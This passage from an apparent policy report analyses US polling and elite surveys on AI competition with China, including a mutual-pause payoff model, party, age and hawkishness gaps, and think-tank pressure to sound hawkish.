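The remaining reply is to make the pause mutual, but the United States would have to trust China to comply. In the mixed view described at the start, a level contest is worth +3 to the United States and a Chinese lead is worth −3. Suppose China keeps its word with probability *q* and takes the lead if it cheats. An agreement to pause is then worth 3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 3. Racing was worth 0.4 when the chance of disaster was 20%, so the agreement is better only if *q* is above about 57%. Someone who gives China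 a one in three chance of complying should refuse to sign, even though they would prefer a pause that both sides kept.

Most Americans seem to doubt that China would keep its side of a pause. In the America's New Majority Project poll, most people did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an AI agreement, and only 4% trusted it a great deal. To people who distrust the party, a mutual pause without inspections is hardly different from a unilateral one, so adding "if China agrees to do the same" to a poll question may not reassure many of them.

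### What other polls suggest about a mutual pause

A University of Maryland survey on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, comes closest to testing support for a mutual ban. Respondents judged arguments for and against a treaty before giving their own view. Between 60% and 64% found each opposing argument convincing, including the argument that American restraint could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. But 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of these weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. At least 34% (60 + 74 − 100) therefore found the argument about enemies convincing and still favored the treaty.

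The result suggests that many people weigh the fear of helping a rival against other concerns, and that a ban with enforcement can win majority support even after people hear the case against it. It may not apply to AI in general, because autonomous weapons have obvious victims and fewer peaceful uses. The treaty would also have covered many countries, while a US-China pause would depend on one distrusted government.

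International action on AI does not always get more support than domestic rules. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 41% preferred international regulation and 24% preferred national regulation. But in the institute's June 2026 survey, 55% supported coordinating with other countries on standards and 26% were opposed, which was weaker support than for any form of federal oversight it tested. The institute's chart describes those other countries as allies, so support for coordinating with China could well be lower.

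The evidence on a unilateral pause is also indirect. The reminder about China in the America's New Majority Project poll cut support for limits on AI by 16 points. Since 2025, polls that don't mention China have found 64% to 68% support for a pause. If telling people that China would carry on has a similar effect to the reminder, support for a unilateral pause would be around half, and support for a long ban would be lower. A mutual pause with inspections would probably get at least as much support as a pause described without mentioning China, but no poll has tested that directly.

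A survey experiment could cheaply test whether support for a pause depends on China pausing too. A pollster would ask random thirds of a sample about the same pause, telling one group that China continues, another that China promises to stop, and the third that China stops and inspectors from both countries can check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups near 50% support, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.1² ≈ 392 people. The total of roughly 1,200 is fewer than Verasight interviewed for a single version of the question.

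## How party, hawkishness and age predict views of the rivalry

Republicans and Democrats give similar answers about making AI safe but quite different ones about beating China. Older people are more eager than younger people for the United States to lead, although in most polls they also worry more about AI. Hawkishness might explain both patterns, since Republicans and older people tend to take a harder line on China. No published survey appears to have tested this directly, and the closest studies support only parts of it.

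### Where the parties differ

In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, counting people who lean towards each party, said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. Another 14% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said this was not too important or not at all important.

A belief that America has fallen behind does not seem to be why Republicans care more. Only 30% of them said China was more advanced in AI, compared with 43% of Democrats. They may be following President Trump, who has said that the country "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", or they may care more about national strength in general. Pew's figures fit both explanations.

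The table ranks ten questions from several polls by the size of the party gap.

| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer friendly cooperation with China to limiting its power (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2025) | 33% | 66% | 33 |
| Prevent Chinese companies from investing in the US (American Compass) | 74% | 43% | 31 |
| Winning the AI race is very or somewhat important (American Compass) | 64% | 39% | 25 |
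| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 54% | 34% | 20 |
| Ban all sales of AI chips to China (American Compass) | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Do not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an AI agreement (America's New Majority Project) | 82% | 66% | 16 |
| Control exports of AI to adversaries (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI (AI Policy Institute) | 83% | 88% | 5 |
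| Prefer mandatory AI standards to no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 77% | 82% | 5 |
| Require safety tests before release (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 72% | 0 |

The partisan gap tends to shrink as the subject moves from China to AI. The pattern appears within single polls as well as between them, though comparisons between polls are rough because pollsters used different samples and answer formats. Among American Compass's respondents, the parties were 31 points apart on Chinese investment and 17 points apart on chip sales. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of national-security testing for powerful models (65% to 56%), but only slightly more supportive of a formal review before release (66% to 64%), a similar policy without the security label.

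Democrats are as hawkish as Republicans on at least one question about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, slightly more Democrats (77%) than Republicans (74%) supported keeping powerful AI away from America's adversaries, although Republicans were 11 points more likely to support export controls. The parties may share the aim but disagree about the method. Swartz reports that in March 2025 majorities in both parties supported limiting China's progress in AI.

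In the institute's data-centre results, 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans chose a ban when the only alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules. That 14-point gap is wider than the one on export controls, which the institute describes as the widest in its study. The institute calls partisan differences on AI "negligible".

### When a gap between groups is real

A party group contains perhaps a third of a poll's sample, and a gap between two parties combines the errors of both groups.

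The AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters has a stated margin of error of 4.2 points, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1. The difference presumably reflects weighting, which makes the estimates less precise. We can allow for this by multiplying the margin for a simple random sample by 4.2/3.1, or about 1.36.

The institute interviewed about 339 Republicans. If it interviewed as many Democrats, the margin of error on the gap between the two parties' shares, *p* and *q*, is 1.36 × 1.96 × √((*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))/339).

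The off switch has the support of 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. This 5-point gap is within the 7.2-point margin of error, so the two parties could have identical views. For export controls, the shares are 72% and 61%. This 11-point gap exceeds the 9.6-point margin of error, so it is probably not due to chance alone.

We should discount even the 11-point gap somewhat, because it is the largest of the 15 that the institute charted. If the parties agreed on everything, chance would still produce a gap this large relative to its margin on about one question in 40. Across 15 unrelated questions, the chance of at least one such gap would be about a third (1 − 0.975¹⁵ = 32%). The 17-point gap on chip sales that American Compass found in a separate sample is better evidence that Republicans are keener on export controls.

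Larger polls shrink the margin of error on the gap between parties, but only slowly. AP-NORC (2026) polled 1,117 adults in May 2026 and gave margins of 5.9 points for Republicans and 5.8 for Democrats, so the margin on the gap between them is √(5.9² + 5.8²) = 8.3 points. Its April poll of 2,596 adults (AP-NORC, 2026) had a margin of 5.7 points on the same gap. Neither poll was large enough to reliably detect a 5-point difference between parties that were both near 50%. With weighting like the AI Policy Institute's, a pollster would need about 1,400 people in each party to bring the margin down to 5 points.

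The 20-point party gap in Pew's survey is well outside the margin of error. The survey had 3,488 respondents and an overall margin of 1.8 points, so the margin on a gap between two groups of about 1,600 would be roughly 4 points.

### Whether the parties disagree about the pace of AI

Polls show that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but the gap between the parties varies from poll to poll. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, as the Los Angeles Times reported it, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast", a gap of about 25 points. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said so, a gap of 5 points. Even if each gap had a margin of error of 8 points, the margin on the 20-point difference between them would be about 11, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

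Timing may help explain why the later poll found a wider party gap. By September Trump was resisting a slowdown for fear of helping China, and Republicans who had no firm view in June may have adopted his by the autumn. A question about pace that had little to do with China in June would then have become partly a question about China. But this explanation remains a guess, because AP-NORC and YouGov recruit respondents in different ways and nobody asked the same people twice.

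Republicans and Democrats also disagree about why the government should act on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely to rate economic growth and competition with countries like China as highly important goals, and Democrats were more likely to choose limiting environmental harm. Most people in both parties rated human control of AI and protecting workers highly.

### Age and gender

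Age divides Americans on the importance of leadership in AI even more than party does. In the Pew survey, 26% of people aged 18 to 29 called it extremely or very important, compared with 37% of those aged 30 to 49, 51% of those aged 50 to 64, and 56% of those aged 65 and over.

Party alone can't explain the age gap in Pew's figures, although older Americans are more likely to be Republicans. If only party mattered, every age group's share would fall between the Democrats' 34% and the Republicans' 54%. The youngest group is 8 points below that range and the oldest is 2 points above it, so age must matter in some other way, at least for young people.

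American Compass found the same pattern on questions about China. Only 31% of Generation Z (people born from 1997 to 2006) said winning the AI race was very or somewhat important, compared with 60% of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964). Among Generation Z, 39% supported a complete ban on chip sales, compared with 69% of boomers. Most of Generation Z (82%) thought the past 25 years of close economic ties with China had been good for the United States on the whole, while boomers were almost evenly split.

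The survey included only 122 members of Generation Z, so the margin of error on any single figure for them is about 9 points. The 30-point gap on chips is too large for that margin to explain. For the oldest generation, with 43 respondents, the margin is about 15 points, so its differences from the boomers mean little.

Young people are also much less alarmed by Chinese progress in AI. Net concern about Chinese hacking was 83 points among boomers and 18 among Generation Z, and net concern about the Chinese military was 77 and 36, respectively.

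Younger people are also calmer about AI in general, at least in most polls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI use was moving too fast. In YouGov's poll, 18% of respondents aged 45 and over called the pace about right, compared with 28% of younger ones. But in September, AP-NORC found more concern about the pace among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older.

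Young people's views may be changing. Fox's December 2025 poll found that the share of voters under 30 who were extremely or very concerned about AI had risen by 13 points in two years, compared with 7 points among all voters.

In the same poll, Fox News found that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to prefer careful development over a fast advance that keeps America ahead of China. Older voters therefore seem more worried about AI but also more willing to speed it up. They could hold both views if they think AI is dangerous and would be more dangerous in Chinese hands. Many supporters of a total chip ban in the American Compass survey gave that reasoning as their main argument.

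Women are more worried about AI than men but less competitive. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. Women were less likely than men to think American leadership very important in Pew's survey, and more likely to choose careful development in Fox's. Between the old and the young, however, the more worried group is more competitive, so worry about AI evidently does not decide on its own whether someone wants to race.

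A single survey cannot show whether today's young adults will become more competitive toward China as they age or keep their present views. People who grew up when China was mainly a trading partner may keep a friendlier view of it. Following the same generations for a decade or more would show this, but pollsters have asked about an AI race with China for less than ten years.

### What counts as a hawk

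American Compass calls someone a "China Hawk" if they see China as a rival or adversary rather than an ally or potential partner, oppose Chinese investment in the United States, and oppose sales of AI chips to China. In its May 2026 survey, 39% of registered voters met all three conditions, 29% met two, 20% met one and 12% met none.

Hawkish views on China tend to go together. About 61% of respondents saw China as a rival or adversary, 59% opposed investment and 58% wanted a complete ban on chip sales. If these opinions were unrelated, about 21% of respondents (0.61 × 0.59 × 0.58) would hold all three. Nearly twice as many do, so the separate answers probably reflect a general attitude to China.

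The measure counts people as hawks only if they oppose chip sales, so a finding that hawks support chip bans would be circular. The label also suggests more hostility than many of these people feel. Among the 39% classed as hawks, 55% wanted Trump to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation with China, and only 24% wanted him to take a hard line that would separate the two economies further.

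Political scientists usually measure two broader attitudes. Militant internationalism is the belief that a country should use or threaten force to protect its interests, and cooperative internationalism is the belief that it should work with other countries through agreements and institutions. Researchers measure them separately because someone may want both a strong army and a treaty. Similarly, some respondents in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment wanted both more military AI and cooperation with China.

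*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measures hawkishness with four statements about force. Three are hawkish and say that war is sometimes necessary to protect the country's interests, that the country needs a strong military to achieve anything in international politics, and that it should do everything it can, including using force, to stop attacks by expansionist states. The fourth, that military force is never justified, is dovish. None of the statements mentions China, so someone who wants to keep Chinese companies out but thinks war is always wrong could be a hawk by American Compass's definition and a dove on this scale.

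Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, defines hawkishness as pessimism about cooperation. In his surveys of Chinese opinion on relations with the United States, this pessimism was correlated with, but distinct from, how favorably people viewed the United States. If the same is true of Americans, some who dislike China may still think a deal could work, while others who feel friendly toward it may doubt that. The three definitions of hawkishness would then identify different people, so "hawks want to race" could be true under one definition and false under another.

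### Hawkishness and support for military AI

Jungherr and his colleagues provide the best evidence that hawkishness shapes opinions about AI. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people for them in each of China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate it was for the military to use AI for six tasks, ranging from analysing satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units with no human involved.

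The researchers then estimated how well each of several attitudes predicted support for military AI, holding constant the other attitudes, age, gender and education. They registered this analysis before collecting the data. A one-point increase on the hawkishness scale predicted a 0.17-point increase in support (95% interval 0.15 to 0.19), and a one-point increase in the belief that AI benefits society predicted a 0.45-point increase.

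The model predicts that a respondent who scores 6 on the hawkishness scale will rate the six uses about 0.7 points higher on average (4 × 0.17) than an otherwise identical respondent who scores 2. If they instead differed by four points in how beneficial they thought AI was, the predicted difference would be larger, at 1.8 points.

The link between hawkishness and support was fairly consistent across the nine countries, so it probably holds in the United States. It also fits Gallup's finding that older adults, men and Republicans are more likely than others to support AI-enabled weapons, since older adults and Republicans are also more confrontational towards China.

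Trust in China, however, had no clear link with support for military AI in any of the nine countries. The researchers asked respondents how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world. Among Americans, trust in their own country was weakly linked with support, which rose 0.06 points for each point of trust. Americans who approve of military AI therefore tend to be people who accept the use of force and trust their own government abroad, and distrust of China adds little. This counts against the idea that fear of China drives American enthusiasm for AI in general. If most Americans distrust China to a similar degree, though, the survey would have had little variation from which to detect an effect.

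People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some respondents may think rival armies are developing AI anyway, so its dangers make military use seem necessary to them. Older Americans may reason similarly. But people may also have rated the risks highly because they thought AI important in every way, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

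Approving of military AI is also different from the racing view. Someone can approve of the army using AI to plan evacuation routes without wanting the country to develop AI as fast as possible. The survey asked about uses of AI but not whether the United States should stay ahead.

### Why party gaps do not show what hawkishness does

Republicans are more hawkish towards China than Democrats are, and they care more about leading in AI. An older survey in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Divisions on US-China Policy* found that Republicans among the public took a fairly hawkish view, seeing China's rise as a critical threat. These findings don't show that Republicans care more about leading in AI because they are more hawkish.

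The table below shows the share of each group that thinks American leadership in AI is very important in two invented situations. In both, three quarters of Republicans and one quarter of Democrats are hawks.

| | Republican hawks | Other Republicans | Democratic hawks | Other Democrats | All Republicans | All Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only hawkishness matters | 64% | 24% | 64% | 24% | 54% | 34% |
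| Only party matters | 54% | 54% | 34% | 34% | 54% | 34% |

The last two columns are identical and match what Pew found, so party totals alone can't show which situation is real. Comparing all hawks with everyone else would not settle it either. Hawkishness has no effect in the second situation, but if the parties are the same size, 49% of hawks and 39% of other people would still call leadership very important, because a larger share of hawks are Republicans.

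To separate the effect of hawkishness from that of party, researchers have to compare hawks and doves within the same party. A regression makes this kind of comparison for many traits at once by estimating how an opinion varies with one trait among people who are alike on the others. Jungherr and his colleagues held age, gender and education constant but not party, so some of the effect they found for hawkishness could be due to party.

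Other regressions on AI adjust for politics but don't predict views of the rivalry. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. Its models adjust for political orientation and include trust and perceived risk as predictors, but not attitudes toward China.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including the United States and China, how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Ideology did not predict their answers once other traits were held constant, but people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, as did people who knew more about AI. Averaging across seven countries could hide a party effect that exists only in the United States. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) provides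 some evidence of such an effect, as Republican officials supported regulation less than Democratic officials of the same age, education, gender and race.

Surveys on AI have measured how party, age and gender relate to the wish to lead, and how hawkishness relates to approval of military uses. It is reasonable to infer from attitudes to China and to force that hawks of either party are more likely to hold the racing view. American Compass has most of the data needed to check this, because the same 1,000 people answered its questions on the AI race, on whether China is a rival, and on Chinese investment. Its published report breaks down the race question by party and generation but not by hawkishness.

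### Zero-sum thinking as a trait

The groups most prone to zero-sum thinking are not the keenest on beating China, which suggests that the racing view does not come from a general habit of zero-sum thinking. Chinoy and colleagues measured this habit in seven waves of an online survey between October 2020 and July 2023.

The researchers asked respondents how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that one ethnic group generally gets richer at the expense of others, that economic gains for non-citizens come at the expense of citizens, that when one country makes more money from trade the other makes less, and that one income class becomes wealthier at the expense of the rest. Answers to the four statements were positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.29 and 0.57, so the researchers treated them as signs of a single trait and combined them into an index from 0 to 1. Combining several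 topics matters because the answer to any one question also reflects what the respondent thinks of its subject, whether that is immigrants or China and AI.

Republicans scored slightly lower on the index than Democrats, though the two distributions overlapped heavily. Republicans were more zero-sum than Democrats only on the statement about citizens and non-citizens. Democrats were more zero-sum on trade between countries, the statement closest to the rivalry with China. Older people scored lower than younger people.

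Younger people and Democrats are thus more zero-sum in their general thinking, but they are the least concerned with winning the AI race. General zero-sum thinking can't explain why Republicans and older people want so strongly to lead. The survey ended in 2023, before the tariff disputes of Trump's second term, so the parties' views on trade may have changed since.

Zero-sum thinking could still matter within each party, because its links to policy views remained when Chinoy and colleagues held party, income and education constant. The most zero-sum Democrats were more likely than other Democrats to want strict immigration controls and to vote for Trump. The researchers suggest that Trump's rhetoric appealed to them because it set groups against each other, and they give China and the United States as one example. Among Republicans, zero-sum thinking made no significant difference to voting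 for Trump.

Zero-sum Democrats may likewise be more eager than other Democrats to beat China in AI, but this is an inference, because the researchers report no results on AI. The closest evidence is their finding that zero-sum thinkers were more likely to support spending on national defence, a link they leave to future work.

People's zero-sum beliefs are also often lopsided. In *The Psychology of Asymmetric Zero-Sum Beliefs*, Roberts and Davidai (2021) found that people in several settings, including international relations, are more prone to believe that others succeed at their expense than that they succeed at others' expense. An American might therefore believe that Chinese progress in AI harms the United States, but that American progress is harmless to China or even good for it.

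Such a person does not hold a strictly zero-sum view. Roughly 16% of American Compass's respondents chose the "helps them and hurts us" argument against chip sales, and some of them may have held only the half of the zero-sum belief that concerns American losses.

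## Whether policymakers see China as a greater threat than the public does

If the officials who write export rules and negotiate with Beijing see China as more dangerous than most Americans do, American policy could be more competitive than polls of the public suggest. The two main surveys of elite opinion on China date from 2022 and 2023, and neither is about AI. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, asked experts and the public about China's infrastructure projects abroad. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, asked foreign policy professionals about China policy in general and whether they felt free to say what they thought.

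### The gap between officials and everyone else

To test the common claim that Americans of all kinds now agree that China is a threat, Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,931 members of the public and 1,270 foreign policy experts in December 2022, with a survey project at the College of William and Mary. The experts were 255 policymakers, 231 think tank researchers and 789 international relations academics. (These figures add up to 1,275, five more than the article's total.) The policymakers had worked on national security, trade or development at the level of assistant director or above under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump in his first term.

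The questions concerned the Belt and Road Initiative, a Chinese programme that has built ports, railways, pipelines and highways around the world since 2013. Some American analysts fear that China lends countries more than they can repay in order to gain control of ports its navy could use. Lin and Ralston chose the initiative because it touches on trade, security and the international order, so a real consensus about China ought to show up in opinions about it.

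Respondents rated how much the initiative threatened the American national interest, from 0 ("not very threatening") to 6 ("very threatening"). Think tank researchers, academics and the public averaged close to the neutral midpoint. Policymakers averaged 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than those groups. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which would be typical for a seven-point scale, a randomly chosen policymaker would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of another group about two-thirds of the time.

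Many members of the public have probably never heard of the Belt and Road Initiative, and people without an opinion tend to choose the middle of a scale. That may explain some of the gap between policymakers and the public, but it can't explain why academics and think tank researchers, who know the subject, also averaged near the midpoint.

Republicans felt more threatened than Democrats in all four groups, but the party gap was 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 points among policymakers, whom commentators often credit with a bipartisan consensus. Two of the three administrations the policymakers had served in were Republican, so their group may have had a larger share of Republicans than the others. That would explain little of its higher average. The smallest difference Lin and Ralston found between policymakers and another group was 0.82 points, and to produce it, the share of Republicans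 would have to be 78 percentage points higher among policymakers (0.82/1.05).

Threat ratings also varied with expertise. Think tank researchers who described themselves as security experts rated the threat about 0.5 points higher than their colleagues did, and East Asia experts rated it 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than other experts. Lin and Ralston attribute this to professional training, saying that security experts tend to see China through the history of great-power wars in Europe, while regional experts know more about the domestic pressures behind Chinese policy, such as the need to find foreign markets for Chinese firms. But people who already worry about China may also be more likely to go into security, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

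Policymakers may be more alarmed because they have read intelligence that academics have not, and Lin and Ralston accept that the policymakers could be right. They also warn against mistaking confidence for knowledge, citing Jeffrey Friedman's research on national security officials. When officials in his study gave statements a 90% chance of being true, the statements were true only 58% of the time.

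### Which Chinese reassurances worked

Lin and Ralston also tested whether anything China said could lower the sense of threat. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether a rival can prove that it means no harm, since an aggressive state has reason to make the same promises. One proposed answer is the costly signal, an action that requires too much sacrifice for an aggressive state to fake. Others put more faith in shared economic interests, or in limited demands that appeal to fairness.

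All respondents read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said at a press conference that worries about Belt and Road activities in Africa were overstated. A control group read nothing more, and the researchers randomly assigned everyone else to read one of three explanations.

| Type of signal | Wang's explanation | Who reacted, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signal | China is waiving and restructuring African countries' debts | Think tank researchers felt less threatened (−0.50) |
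| Mutual gains | The projects create growth that benefits Africa, and could benefit the United States if it joined in | Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts felt less threatened (about −0.5) |
| Fairness | The United States invests in Africa too, so criticism of China is hypocritical | Policymakers and the public felt more threatened (about +0.23) |

The mutual-gains result is the most relevant to zero-sum views, because Wang's statement in that version described the initiative as a "non-zero-sum enterprise". Security experts, who started out more worried than their colleagues, became about half a point less worried, although someone who believed that every Chinese gain was an American loss should have dismissed the statement. Lin and Ralston think a modest idea of mutual gain, without the old hope that trade would make China liberal, could still appeal to people who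 disagree about the threat, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from one survey.

They think status explains the reaction to the fairness claim. People who do not see the other side as an equal can hear a demand for equal treatment as a challenge, and Chinese officials often make such demands.

Several of these results are uncertain because the groups were small. Dividing each sample into four would leave about 64 policymakers and 58 think tank researchers per version, compared with about 480 members of the public. If the standard deviation was again 1.5 points, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is 1.96 × 1.5 × √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of people who read each version. That gives about 0.2 points for the public and just over 0.5 for policymakers and think tank researchers. On this estimate, the public's reaction to the fairness claim was barely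 larger than chance could produce, and the think tank result was borderline. The policymakers' reaction of 0.23 was much too small to distinguish from no reaction.

Testing three signals on four groups also means 12 comparisons, so there was about a 46% chance that at least one would look significant by luck, even without the separate analyses of security experts and Republicans.

The small number of respondents per version also weakens the most pessimistic interpretation of the experiment, that policymakers have made up their minds. Lin and Ralston note that no signal seemed to reassure them, but the experiment would probably have missed a signal that lowered their sense of threat by a third of a point. Actual debt relief might also persuade people who were not persuaded by one sentence about it from a foreign minister.

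### The professionals who advise them

Cerny and Truex surveyed staff, fellows and other affiliates of American think tanks and research organisations. Between August and October 2023 they emailed 7,841 people at 102 organisations, and 495 took the survey. About two thirds of respondents worked for a think tank or other nongovernmental organisation and 23% for a university. Only 3% were working in government at the time, although 43% had done so at some point. Cerny and Truex also interviewed 55 people at length.

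About 86% of these professionals had an unfavorable opinion of the People's Republic of China, and they gave it an average of 33 on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The Chicago Council found an average of 24 among Americans in August 2024. The surveys' wording and dates differ, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support the idea that think tank professionals are more hostile to China than the public is.

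The professionals agreed much less about what to do. The table shows the answers of the 273 people promised anonymity, which Cerny and Truex weighted to match the party mix of the Washington area. Those not shown were neutral or gave no answer.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The US should cooperate with China on issues of shared concern | 78% | 13% |
| The US military should defend Taiwan if China invades | 57% | 24% |
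| Without rapid action to contain China, the security of the US and its allies will be in jeopardy | 34% | 43% |
| China is a "whole-of-society threat" to the US | 33% | 49% |
| In the long run, engagement with China was a failure | 28% | 43% |
| The US should restrict Chinese students' access to its universities | 17% | 63% |
| The president should declare a new Cold War with China | 3% | 93% |

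The professionals were more dovish than the public on some of these questions. Among the professionals, 17% supported restricting Chinese students, compared with 46% of Americans in the Chicago Council's 2024 survey and 41% in 2025. The professionals were more hawkish than the public on the use of force, as the Chicago Council's surveys of leaders also found.

At least 12% of these professionals (78 + 34 − 100) wanted both cooperation and rapid containment. But support for one was negatively correlated with support for the other (−0.30), whereas support for military AI and support for cooperation were almost unrelated in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment with the public. People who work on China may see more tension between competition and cooperation, or the word "contain" may seem less compatible with cooperation than spending on AI does.

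Republicans, people with military experience and junior professionals were the most confrontational, and women were slightly less confrontational than men. The result for junior professionals is surprising because young people in the general public are friendlier to China than older people are. Perhaps hawkish young people are more likely to want to work in national security, or perhaps junior professionals learn early which views get people promoted. The parties overlapped considerably, and some Democrats were much more hawkish than some Republicans.

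One interviewee said the field agreed on the problem but not on the solution. Another said there was a fuzzy consensus from a distance that China was bad, but clear divisions up close. For instance, the debate was over how large a weapons package to sell Taiwan, and hardly anyone openly asked whether to abandon the island.

The sample has a serious weakness. Only 6.3% of the people Cerny and Truex contacted responded, and 73% of those leaned Democratic. Weighting gives more influence to the 56 who leaned Republican, which changes the results. Without weighting, support for cooperation was 90%. The weighted figures for the anonymous group therefore depend heavily on the answers of perhaps 30 Republicans, who may not be typical of Republicans in Washington. Both researchers identify as Democrats and are publicly known as less confrontational on China, which they acknowledge may have discouraged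 some people from responding.

### Pressure to sound tough

When Cerny and Truex asked whether respondents or their colleagues had ever felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, 22% said yes. The figure was 34% among the least confrontational quarter of the sample and 16% among the most confrontational. About 75 people described the pressure, and 60 of those accounts involved pressure to be more hawkish or more critical of China. One respondent recalled senior think tank staff suggesting changes to a paper to make China look more threatening than the respondent believed it was. Such direct interference was rare, and most interviewees felt able to speak freely among close colleagues.

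More often, people had learned which opinions were safe. Several avoided the word "engagement" because it would mark them as marginal. In some settings, such as meetings with officials or on Capitol Hill, others acknowledged the security concerns about China before arguing for a more moderate policy. Cerny and Truex call this habit "discourse mirroring". One interviewee estimated that colleagues who were a five on a ten-point scale of hawkishness would talk as if they were a seven, and called the result "hawkflation". Hawks did not report needing to borrow doves' language, although a few people in international development had felt pressure to support cooperation with China. Chinese American interviewees said that others questioned their loyalty.

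Cerny and Truex ran an experiment to test whether respondents exaggerated. They told a random half that their answers were anonymous. They told the other half that the researchers could see their answers, and asked them to type in their names. If professionals sound more hawkish when others are watching, the second group should have given tougher answers.

Across the whole sample, giving their names made little difference to people's answers. The researchers had predicted that junior people would change their answers the most, but naming had no clear effect on them. Senior people who had given their names rated China about five points colder on the thermometer and were more likely to call it an enemy. The only consistent effect was among the 108 people who had reported pressure. In that group, those who had given their names were more likely to call China an enemy, to want rapid containment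 and to want the military to defend Taiwan. Most of these differences were between a quarter and half a point on a five-point scale.

That finding fits the interviews, but it is fragile for three reasons. First, Cerny and Truex had not planned to analyze this group separately. Second, they asked about pressure at the end of the survey, after some respondents had given their names, and people may be less willing to admit to feeling pressure when they can be identified. The people who reported pressure in the two halves may therefore not have been comparable. Third, people with warmer views of China were more likely to quit when asked for their names, leaving about 220 in the named group and 273 in the anonymous one. Cerny and Truex argue that these departures lead them to underestimate the effect, but the departures could also have inflated it, because losing doves makes a group more hawkish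 on average even if nobody changes an answer.

If some people in the profession do exaggerate how tough their views are, colleagues with doubts will conclude that hardly anyone shares them. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. It would help explain why so many interviewees complained of groupthink even though the anonymous answers in the table show that the profession is divided.

### Leaders and the public in the Chicago Council's surveys

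The Chicago Council on Global Affairs has surveyed American foreign policy leaders alongside the public for decades, most recently with the University of Texas. The leaders include executive branch officials, congressional staff, academics, think tank scholars, journalists and people from business, unions, religious institutions and other interest groups. In 2020 the Council surveyed 927 of them and compared their answers with the public's by party.

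| 2020 question | Republican leaders | Democratic leaders | Gap | Republican public | Democratic public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rise is a critical threat | 85% | 45% | 40 | 67% | 47% | 20 |
| Limit China's power rather than cooperate | 88% | 44% | 44 | 64% | 36% | 28 |
| Use US troops to defend Taiwan | 85% | 63% | 22 | 43% | 40% | 3 |

Democratic leaders were no more likely than Democratic voters to see China as a critical threat, but Republican leaders were much more likely to do so than Republican voters. Lin and Ralston also found a wider party gap among policymakers, and the agreement between two separate surveys with different questions makes this pattern more credible. On Taiwan, however, leaders of both parties were far more willing than their voters to go to war.

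In the most recent comparison, from 2024, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Republican Foreign Policy Experts Signal Strong Support for Taiwan* that 80% of Republican leaders saw China's territorial ambitions as a critical threat, compared with 55% of independents and 46% of Democrats. Majorities of leaders in every party favored using the US Navy to break a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, even if that risked a direct conflict, while the public was opposed. Neither leaders nor the public wanted to send troops to the island.

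On trade, however, the public was more suspicious than leaders were, at least outside the Republican Party. Among Democratic leaders, 65% thought trade with China did more to strengthen American national security than to weaken it, but Democratic voters were about evenly split. Independent leaders mostly agreed with Democratic leaders, while 54% of independent voters thought trade weakened security.

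Leaders and the public came closer together when the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2024) stopped making them choose between cooperating with China and limiting its power. When it offered a third option, to cooperate when appropriate and limit China's growth when appropriate, majorities of leaders in every party chose it, as did 55% of the public. No Republican leader chose cooperation alone, but the sample included only about 57 Republican leaders, so the true share could be as high as 5%.

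*What's Worrying US Foreign Policy Leaders Ahead of the 2024 Election* (Busby, Tama and colleagues, 2024) reports that 42 of the 471 leaders in the sample were in the executive branch and 32 were congressional staff. The largest block, 180 people, came from interest groups, including 88 from business. The researchers weighted each professional group equally, so each of the 22 journalists counted about five times as much as each of the 113 academics. A result for "leaders" in these surveys is an average over American institutions, and officials make up only a small part of it.

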